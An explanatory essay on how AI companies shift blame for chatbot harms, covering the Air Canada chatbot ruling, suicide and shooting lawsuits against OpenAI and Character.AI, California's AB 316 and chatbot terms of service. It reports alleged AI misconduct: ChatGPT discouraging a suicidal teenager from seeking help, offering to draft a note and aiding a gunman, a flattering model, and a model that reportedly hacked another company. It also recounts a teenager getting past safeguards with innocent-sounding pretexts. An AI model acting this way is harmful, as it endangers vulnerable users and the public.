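# How AI companies deflect blame for chatbot harms: user misuse, disclaimers and outside auditors

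## Blame avoidance and the Air Canada chatbot case

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Airlines and banks use chatbots to answer customers, and companies such as OpenAI and Character.AI offer them to the public as assistants or companions. Some chatbot answers are wrong, and a few are dangerous. Customers have lost money on bad advice, and several families have sued over a relative's suicide. The developer, which builds the AI model, and the deployer, which offers the system to users, may each be held responsible for such harm. Often one company does both.

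A company facing a complaint can say that the chatbot acted on its own, that the user misused it, that the contract puts the risk on the user, or that an outside body had checked the system. Any of these may be true, but each also saves the company money if a court or the public accepts it. For forty years, political scientists have studied this kind of incentive to avoid blame.

### The theory of blame avoidance

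The American political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that people in public office care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. A pensioner whose payments shrink, for example, is more likely to remember it on election day than one whose payments grow. Hinterleitner and Sager add in *Anticipatory and Reactive Forms of Blame Avoidance* that officials respond to the threat they perceive, so a government that feels safe may push through an unpopular policy without trying to avoid blame.

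Blame avoidance, in this literature, is conduct meant to reduce the blame a person or organisation receives for a bad outcome, whether or not the blame is deserved. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorted its methods into three types:

- Presentational strategies rely on argument and framing, such as excuses, justifications and changes of subject. An airline whose chatbot gave wrong advice replies that the customer should have read the website.
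- Agency strategies arrange who is formally responsible. A bank buys its chatbot from a supplier and sends complaints there.
- Policy strategies use an organisation's rules and routines. A clinic sets its chatbot to answer every question about medicines with "see a doctor", whether or not that helps.

Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish between how officials prepare for blame before anything has gone wrong and how they publicly contest it once they are blamed. They classify agency and policy strategies as preparation. A company prepares in the same way when it writes terms of service years before any accident.

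Weaver and Hood wrote about governments, and some of their theory changes when applied to firms. Voters judge a government's whole record every few years without giving reasons, while a court judges one event under a rule that lists what the claimant must prove, and can hold missing evidence against the party that should have produced it. A company that loses owes money, and it can estimate the amount in advance, insure against it or settle. Customers can leave, but only if they learn that the chatbot misled somebody. Lawyers are expected to raise every arguable defence, so a weak argument in court is weaker evidence of bad faith than the same argument in a minister's speech.

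In other ways, firms can shift blame more easily than officials can. Shifting responsibility takes formal authority, as Hinterleitner and Sager point out, and an official's subordinates or neighbours may resist. A company that drafts its own terms meets little resistance from customers who click "agree". A minister who delegates a task also gives up the credit if it goes well, whereas a company that calls its chatbot autonomous after a failure keeps collecting the revenue.

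Blame avoidance theory explains why an organisation would want to shift blame, but not whether doing so is fair in a particular case. That depends on who had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. An obligation may come from the law, from a promise, or from offering the service at all. Capacity means knowing enough about the danger and being reasonably able to act on it. A company that had both is evading responsibility if it blames someone else. If a user spent hours defeating a safeguard to hurt someone, much of the blame belongs with the user. Blame is harder to assign when one party had the obligation and another had the capacity.

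### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case of a company denying responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced rate for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied, in a message Moffatt saved as a screenshot, that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page, where the airline stated that its policy did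 not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket out for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for $845.38. An Air Canada representative had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent months trying to get the money. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the screenshot to Air Canada. A representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada did not give a refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

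Moffatt brought the claim without a lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their relationship as service provider and consumer.

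Air Canada first argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could not claim after travelling. The chatbot had misdescribed that rule, so this argument could succeed only if the airline was not responsible for the error. The airline also argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Reliance on the chatbot was therefore reasonable.

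The airline then invoked its tariff, the document containing its contract terms with passengers. It described the relevant terms but did not file them. Rivers held that a company cannot prove what a contract contains without producing it, so the defence failed. The case leaves open whether a suitable clause would have protected Air Canada if the airline had produced it.

The case became famous for Air Canada's argument that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. Rivers wrote that "in effect" it was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. Later writers often print his interpretation as the airline's own words. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a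 bill on AI defences, does so, relying on a BBC article. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the airline's claim. Air Canada's actual argument was broader, because it would also have covered a human clerk on the telephone, and it did not depend on the chatbot being a legal person.

Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's own line items add up to $670.88, because its calculation contains two $10 errors, both at Moffatt's expense. Interest and fees brought the order to $812.02. Rivers did not deduct anything for the coupon.

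The result is easy to defend in terms of obligation and capacity. Air Canada wrote the fare policy and ran both the chatbot and the page that contradicted it, and its representative had said the airline could correct the error. Moffatt had some capacity to catch the error, since he could have opened the link, but a customer has no duty to check an airline's website for errors.

The case is weaker evidence about modern AI than its fame suggests. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have just displayed sentences an employee had written.

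The ruling has little weight as precedent. *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, by the law firm AHBL, describes the tribunal as an online, quasi-judicial body that hears claims of up to $5,000. Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone, and no court has to follow his decision. Daly (2024) discussed the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, part of an email exchange among law academics a week after the ruling. He noted that an employee had represented the airline, that the tribunal generally does not allow lawyers, and that it was unclear whether the employee had any legal training. Steve Hedley, who began the exchange, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes to follow.

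### Reasons to treat the output as something else

Air Canada gave no reasons for its position, but Barry Allan of the University of Otago, writing in the exchange with Daly, suggested that the airline may have had defamation law in mind. Courts, most obviously in England, have held that Google is not responsible for search results that appear without human intervention. It is somewhat strained to call a sentence a company's statement if nobody there wrote it or read it before a customer did.

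Another reason is that negligence law generally asks whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that machine-learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blameworthy conduct to them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, similarly wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses some words over others.

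The unpredictability of a chatbot's answers is a real difficulty, but it is a limited defence. A company that cannot predict a particular false sentence may still know that its system produces false sentences. It can test for them, restrict the topics, or send every refund question to a fixed page. The argument from unpredictability is strongest when a company has taken such measures and the harm is of a new kind. The search-engine comparison suits a chatbot that summarises other people's websites much better than one that explains its owner's prices.

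Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, instead used a free-speech defence in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother alleged in a federal court in Florida that her son died by suicide because of his interactions with the app's chatbot. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the company argued that the chatbot generated speech that its users had a right to receive under the First Amendment to the United States Constitution.

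That argument rests on the interests of listeners, so it does not need the chatbot to be a person or to have rights of its own. People have an interest in reading and hearing as well as in speaking, and heavy damages for words could lead a company to withhold them from everyone, including the many users they would never have harmed. Pi and colleagues describe Character.AI as treating the AI like a human speaker, but this description leaves out listeners' interests, which are the hardest part of the argument to dismiss.

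In 2025 the court held that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but it was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to the National Law Review. The court therefore did not accept the defence at that early stage, but left open whether it might succeed later. Character.AI had also argued that its chatbot was a service and so fell outside product liability law. The court treated it as a product for claims about specific design features and let much of the suit go forward. The ruling did not decide whether the company had caused the death. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal.

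If courts fully accepted the free-speech argument, the law would leave some harm uncompensated for the sake of other listeners, much as it does with books, but responsibility would not move to the chatbot. The argument is stronger for fiction and opinion than for a statement of refund terms. It is weaker still against a claim about design, such as that an app lacked a safeguard for children, because a company can often add the safeguard without suppressing any particular idea.

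### Forty-three disputes over AI

Air Canada and Character.AI both drew attention because their arguments were unusual. Pi and colleagues looked at a wider set of cases. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", and added cases from the news and two earlier academic collections. That gave 87 candidates. They kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped there because further cases added nothing new to their categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed on twelve cases, mostly because the checker had found further sources, and settled those by discussion. The responses fell into six types.

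| Response | Example in Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada disowned its chatbot's advice |
| Denying or playing down the harm | An executive at NEDA, an eating-disorder charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the charity later had to acknowledge the problem |
| Restricting who may complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it, and lost |
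| Justifying the system | Arkansas officials defended an algorithm that cut many disabled people's home-care hours as "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding little, or late | Arkansas paid some claimants what they had lost but resisted an audit of the algorithm |

Several of these are presentational strategies in Hood's sense. Others depend on arrangements made earlier, such as a confidentiality agreement or a contract with a vendor. Workday, which sells hiring software, argued that its clients made the hiring decisions. One organisation can also use several at once. Air Canada denied responsibility, yet it had already promised to fix the chatbot and had offered a coupon. Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any individual lawsuit against it had ended. A company's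 position in court is therefore a poor guide to whether it accepts in practice that something needs fixing.

The 43 cases cannot show how common any response is, because Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which they warn favour high-profile disputes. A company that refunds a customer on the first email makes no news and never enters the sample. Many of the organisations in the sample are public bodies, not companies. Labelling a response as blame avoidance also does not show whether it was justified. The researchers allow that blaming a human operator may sometimes be valid, and the same must be true of denying responsibility, since people sometimes sue the wrong party.

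### California's AB 316

California law now bars the simplest form of the autonomy argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers developers, deployers and businesses that use somebody else's system. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

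Legislators were acting pre-emptively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence, and it cited Air Canada as its example of an attempt. The bill's opponents, the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, did not defend the argument. They worried that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate amended the text on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to a later bill analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025).

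The version the California Legislature enacted largely answers that worry, because it lets a defendant raise every other affirmative defence and present evidence on causation or foreseeability. A developer therefore cannot argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. Both arguments may rest on much the same testimony, so the law's practical effect depends on how strictly judges separate them. As of early December 2026, news coverage had reported no ruling that applied the law, although many trial court orders go unreported.

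Outside court, companies still describe failures as things their AI systems did autonomously. In August 2026, SHOOTonline carried a report that Meta had disclosed that one of its models accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by its AI agents, rejects talk of "rogue" systems and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable from the way OpenAI tested its models.

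Under AB 316, a company in California can no longer blame the chatbot, but it can still show the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", including the person who was using it. The comparative fault rule reduces an injured person's compensation by their own share of the fault.

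## Blaming the user: the misuse defence in chatbot lawsuits

A company that points to a user's conduct may be asking a court to reduce the damages it owes under comparative fault, or to find that it owes nothing because the user's misuse caused the harm. OpenAI made both arguments in November 2025 in its answer to a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot discouraged their son from seeking help and offered to help him write a suicide note.

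OpenAI denied liability. According to an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss (*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*), the company argued that the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have the consent of a parent or guardian and prohibit all users from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also blamed Raine for not heeding warnings and other people for not responding to his "obvious signs of distress". According to Claims Journal (2025), its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times".

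OpenAI's argument about causation rests on Raine's history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's point that he told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. If he would have died anyway, ChatGPT did not cause his death. But his earlier vulnerability does not settle whether he would have, because a chatbot can increase the danger to someone already at risk. The same messages also help his parents show what information OpenAI's system had.

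OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for content from other people. The law plainly covers users' comments on a social network. It fits ChatGPT less well because the chatbot composes its own replies, although the user's messages shape them. It remains uncertain how courts will apply the law to AI.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Raine used GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattering and agreeing with users. Edelson says OpenAI rushed it to market without full testing and twice changed its Model Spec, the rulebook for ChatGPT's behaviour, so that the chatbot had to engage in discussions of self-harm. OpenAI says the model passed thorough mental health testing before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's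 suicide* reports that an OpenAI developer had recently called the model "insufficiently aligned", though he was speaking generally and not about Raine.

Both sides also cite message counts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint, in which the parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of their son's mentions of suicide and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help. Each referral shows that a safeguard worked at that moment, but a hundred of them also suggest that the system kept detecting a danger that referrals were not resolving.

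OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selective portions of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The quoted excerpts are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much the chatbot contributed to the death.

### Why foreseeability matters

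A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the customer used it wrongly. People often stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though it was made for sitting. The maker has a much better defence if someone saws off a leg and then sits down. In California, misuse generally defeats a claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation through comparative fault.

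This is a problem for a company that relies on its own terms. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that it expected some people to try, as are its hotline messages and monitoring system. The plaintiffs' memorandum filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also cites a Pew Research finding that twice as many teenagers were using ChatGPT for schoolwork as in 2023. Given that finding, a company can hardly call a teenage user unforeseeable, even one without a parent's consent.

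A company whose rules prohibit a misuse cannot easily claim that the misuse surprised it, but foreseeing a misuse does not by itself put the company at fault. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective or that the company was careless, and a clear rule with a working safeguard behind it may help show the opposite. That requirement addresses the reasonable objection that companies will write fewer warnings if every warning counts against them.

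Foreseeability also depends on the kind of harm. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, considered a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company can know that some users are suicidal without knowing that one of them will kill a relative.

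OpenAI's best argument in *Raine* is that Adam Raine deliberately got around its safeguards. No company can stop every lie, and someone who lies to a safety system takes on some responsibility for what follows, but how much depends on how hard the safeguard was to defeat. Raine's parents say that he easily bypassed the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. They also allege that OpenAI, in its Model Spec, told GPT-4o to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. If they are right, OpenAI had instructed its model to accept the kind of excuse Raine offered.

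Whether OpenAI could have prevented the harm is also in dispute. The complaint, as summarised by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, alleges that the company could shut down dangerous chats and had programmed ChatGPT to refuse other requests automatically, including some that would infringe copyright. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that users who discuss suicide find it jarring to be cut off, so the company trained ChatGPT to keep talking while directing them to helplines. That policy may be sensible for a user's first message about suicide, but it is harder to defend after 200 flags, when the company could have considered a step between another referral and ending the chat, such as handing the conversation to a person.

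### Crimes committed with a chatbot's help

The misuse defence is more persuasive when the user commits a crime against strangers. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on the place, time and weapon, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued the company in August, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

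OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources online and had not encouraged anything illegal. In September 2026 the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

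This argument has considerable merit. The gunman chose to kill, and the law does not usually require a business to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. Hunters, novelists and students ask many of the same questions about firearms. A company also cannot read every conversation. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' memorandum in the California cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, it would put about 70,000 innocent people under suspicion every week. Many of them would have been confiding things they had told nobody else. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI said in 2025 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

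These points excuse a failure to call the police better than they excuse continuing to answer. A chatbot can refuse the next question without reporting anyone, and a mistaken refusal harms an innocent user far less than a police visit. Joshi's complaint, quoted in Orlando Weekly, is partly about the continued answers. It alleges that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" or that OpenAI never designed it to recognise the threat. Whether that is fair depends on how much the accused revealed, and in what order. A system can infer very little from one question about ammunition, but a lot more if the user also asks about crowds and timing. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, and Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

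OpenAI has a harder case to answer over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because it knew more in that case. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), recounts earlier press reports that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and that employees had discussed telling the police but decided against it. In a motion to dismiss that became public in largely unredacted form on 7 December 2026, OpenAI argues that the law did not oblige it to report her.

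In some places, psychotherapists must act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI denies that a chatbot's developer has any such special duty. The comparison is imperfect, because a therapist knows the patient, has professional training and treats a limited number of people. But therapists have this duty partly because they learn of dangers nobody else can see, and a company may also learn of such a danger when its staff review an account and ban its owner.

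OpenAI says in the same motion that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. As with the referrals in *Raine*, these figures show that safeguards operated, but not what ChatGPT provided on other occasions. The plaintiffs claim that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version and used ChatGPT over 90% less afterwards. This supports OpenAI's position on the update, but it also means she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban.

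### Where the lawsuits stand

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve cases, including *Raine*, into a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. Coordination lets one judge decide the legal issues that similar cases share. Lawyers for the bereaved families who requested it expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each case, so a ruling on misuse could affect them all. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordination judge took over, which delayed *Raine*, the oldest of them.

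Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and that their lawyers expect those cases to join the proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes how the families were still fighting OpenAI there at the start of December.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed its suit on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and in September it asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company added safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded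 claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix). The misuse defence is a weak answer to that charge, because if a company told parents that a product was safe for teenagers when it was not, the statement was misleading however any particular teenager behaved.

As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether misuse defeats a claim of this kind. The few orders so far concern other matters. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's federal suit because the mother's estate was suing in state court. He refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. He did not decide who was to blame for the deaths. On the same day, 13 April, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May,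 according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That temporary order did not settle liability, but it shows that OpenAI can lock out a named user once someone has identified the danger.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

If one of these cases reaches trial, a jury may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short scenarios about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Each scenario had a victim, a user and a deployer.

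The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned rules for converting fault into payments and repeated the task while a calculator showed the financial consequences.

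Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both scenarios, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Participants blamed the AI more often in the scenarios where the deployer had contributed to the harm. They did so in 40% of responses to the leaked manuscript and 37% of responses to the lost data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

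Nguyen and colleagues studied where the AI's share of the blame goes when the AI can no longer be blamed. They call it "blame leakage" when some of that share shifts to the victim or the user. They measured leakage against two baselines, each based on a plausible view of what should happen. The first is that the deployer is responsible for its system and should take on the AI's entire share. The second is that everyone else should take on part of the AI's share, in proportion to the blame they already bear.

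One participant's answers about the leaked manuscript illustrate both:

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

By the first measure, 25 points leaked, because the victim's share rose by 15 and the user's by 10. By the stricter second measure, about 17 points leaked, which is how far the victim and user together exceeded their proportional shares. Only 15 of the 25 points came from the AI's share. The other 10 came from the deployer, whose share fell instead of rising.

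Suppose the loss is $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share. The deployer would owe $30,000, rather than the $55,000 it would owe if it also had to cover the AI's share. The user would owe $45,000, and the victim would bear the AI's $25,000. If the user had no money, the victim would recover only $30,000.

Of the 97 responses that blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed leakage by the first measure: 23 to the victim only, 31 to the user only and 17 to both. By the stricter measure, which excludes two responses that had put all the fault on the AI, 26 of 95 (27%) did. The gap between these figures mostly reflects a disagreement about fairness. The larger figure suits readers who think a deployer should answer for its system as an employer answers for an employee. The smaller one is better evidence that people actively moved blame towards the victim or the user.

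Nguyen and colleagues relate this to the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it. Her idea concerned operators, such as pilots, who have training and a job to supervise the machine, both of which chatbot users often lack.

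No participant in the experiment read a statement from a company, so the results cannot show whether saying "the user broke our rules" shifts blame, or by how much. A direct test would show that statement to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still available, so some of the leakage may be ordinary changes of mind. Participants answered alone after reading one-paragraph descriptions of accidents, whereas a jury hears both sides and deliberates.

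Knowing the financial consequences made little difference. Some American states deny compensation to a victim who bears at least half the fault, and some let a victim collect the whole award from one defendant. Among participants who learned a rule with such a threshold, 10 of 258 responses crossed it in the last phase, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not learn one.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, meaning that the victim can collect the full award from either. In the manuscript example, the victim could recover $75,000 from the deployer even if the user had no money. The victim would still lose the other $25,000, because joint liability does not restore what a jury deducts for the victim's own fault.

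## Terms of service and disclaimers: what they can and cannot shift

The forbidden-use rules that OpenAI cited in *Raine* are part of a longer contract that users accept before they start. The latest version of those rules is OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Other parts of the contract cover who bears the loss if an answer is wrong and where a user can complain. Air Canada could not rely on its own terms because it did not file them as evidence. AI companies publish their terms online, so a dispute is more likely to depend on whether a court will enforce them.

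### Five kinds of clause

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside most of Europe, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from 8 October 2025, and the terms that Microsoft (2025) wrote for its Copilot assistant from 24 October 2025. They overlap heavily:

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warranty | Service comes "as is" | Service comes "as is" and "as available" | "no guarantees or promises about how Copilot will operate" |
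| No reliance | Output is not "a sole source of truth" | No relying on output "without independently confirming" it | "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" |
| Limitation of liability | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None in the Copilot terms themselves |
| Indemnity | Business users only | All users | All users |
| Disputes | Arbitration, no class actions | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration for US users, no class actions |

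A warranty is a promise about quality, and a sale often includes one by law unless the seller excludes it. If a company excludes it, a user who gets a wrong answer has still received what the company promised in the contract.

The no-reliance clause helps companies against claims like Moffatt's, because it is harder to call a user's reliance reasonable if the user agreed to check everything.

A limitation of liability applies even when the company is at fault. Anthropic excludes losses "even if the damages are foreseeable". If the clauses hold, a user who pays $20 a month and loses $5,000 because of the company's careless error could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Neither sum would have covered the $650.88 in damages that Moffatt won from Air Canada.

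An indemnity makes the user cover the provider's losses when somebody else sues. If Copilot writes a false accusation about a user's neighbour, the user posts it, and the neighbour sues Microsoft, the company can ask the user to pay its lawyers.

Arbitration replaces the judge and jury with a private decision-maker. OpenAI's users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still bring individual claims in small claims court. The ban on class actions probably matters more, because few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240, but a lawyer might take the case for 100,000 people who had each lost that much.

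In Hood's scheme, a warning on the chat screen is a presentational strategy, because it affects how people see the product, and it fails if nobody notices it. A liability cap is closer to a policy strategy, a standing rule that the company applies to every customer, because it changes who pays even if nobody reads it. The indemnity also resembles an agency strategy, since it makes the user formally answerable for something the company's system wrote.

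### The *Terms of (Ab)Use* study

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six chatbots from an EU consumer's viewpoint. Two are from established technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the United States (Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek) and two from newer American developers (ChatGPT and Claude). The terms ran to 21 documents, which the researchers archived on 6 November 2025.

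Two researchers read each service's terms and answered a list of 59 questions, such as who is liable if an output breaks the rules. In 57 cases only one of them recorded an answer, and in 29 their answers differed. They resolved these discrepancies with a colleague who had experience of legal terms. So many discrepancies suggest that the documents are hard to follow even for researchers with a checklist.

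All six companies made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the chatbot produced. None accepted liability for outputs or promised accuracy, and none explained how a user might control what the model wrote. All six warned of technical faults such as inaccuracy, but none warned of specific harms to the user, including harm to mental health and the kind of danger alleged in *Raine*.

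Pandit and colleagues object mainly that users carry responsibility without control. The company chooses the training data and the filters, and it adds hidden instructions to whatever the user types. A user who gets a bad output can only rephrase the request. As an example, they cite X, which held users alone responsible when its chatbot Grok produced child sexual abuse material.

This objection is strongest when a chatbot produces something harmful that nobody asked for. It is weaker when a user asks for a nasty rumour about a colleague and then posts it, because the user chose to do both. A fair clause would distinguish between these cases, but the six companies' terms mostly do not.

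The study's yes-or-no codes don't capture some differences between companies. For example, in its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses it causes by breaking the contract, or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. The document is undated and may differ from the April 2025 version that the researchers coded as accepting no liability for outputs. The researchers also left out advertising and on-screen messages, so their results cover only what companies wrote in their contracts.

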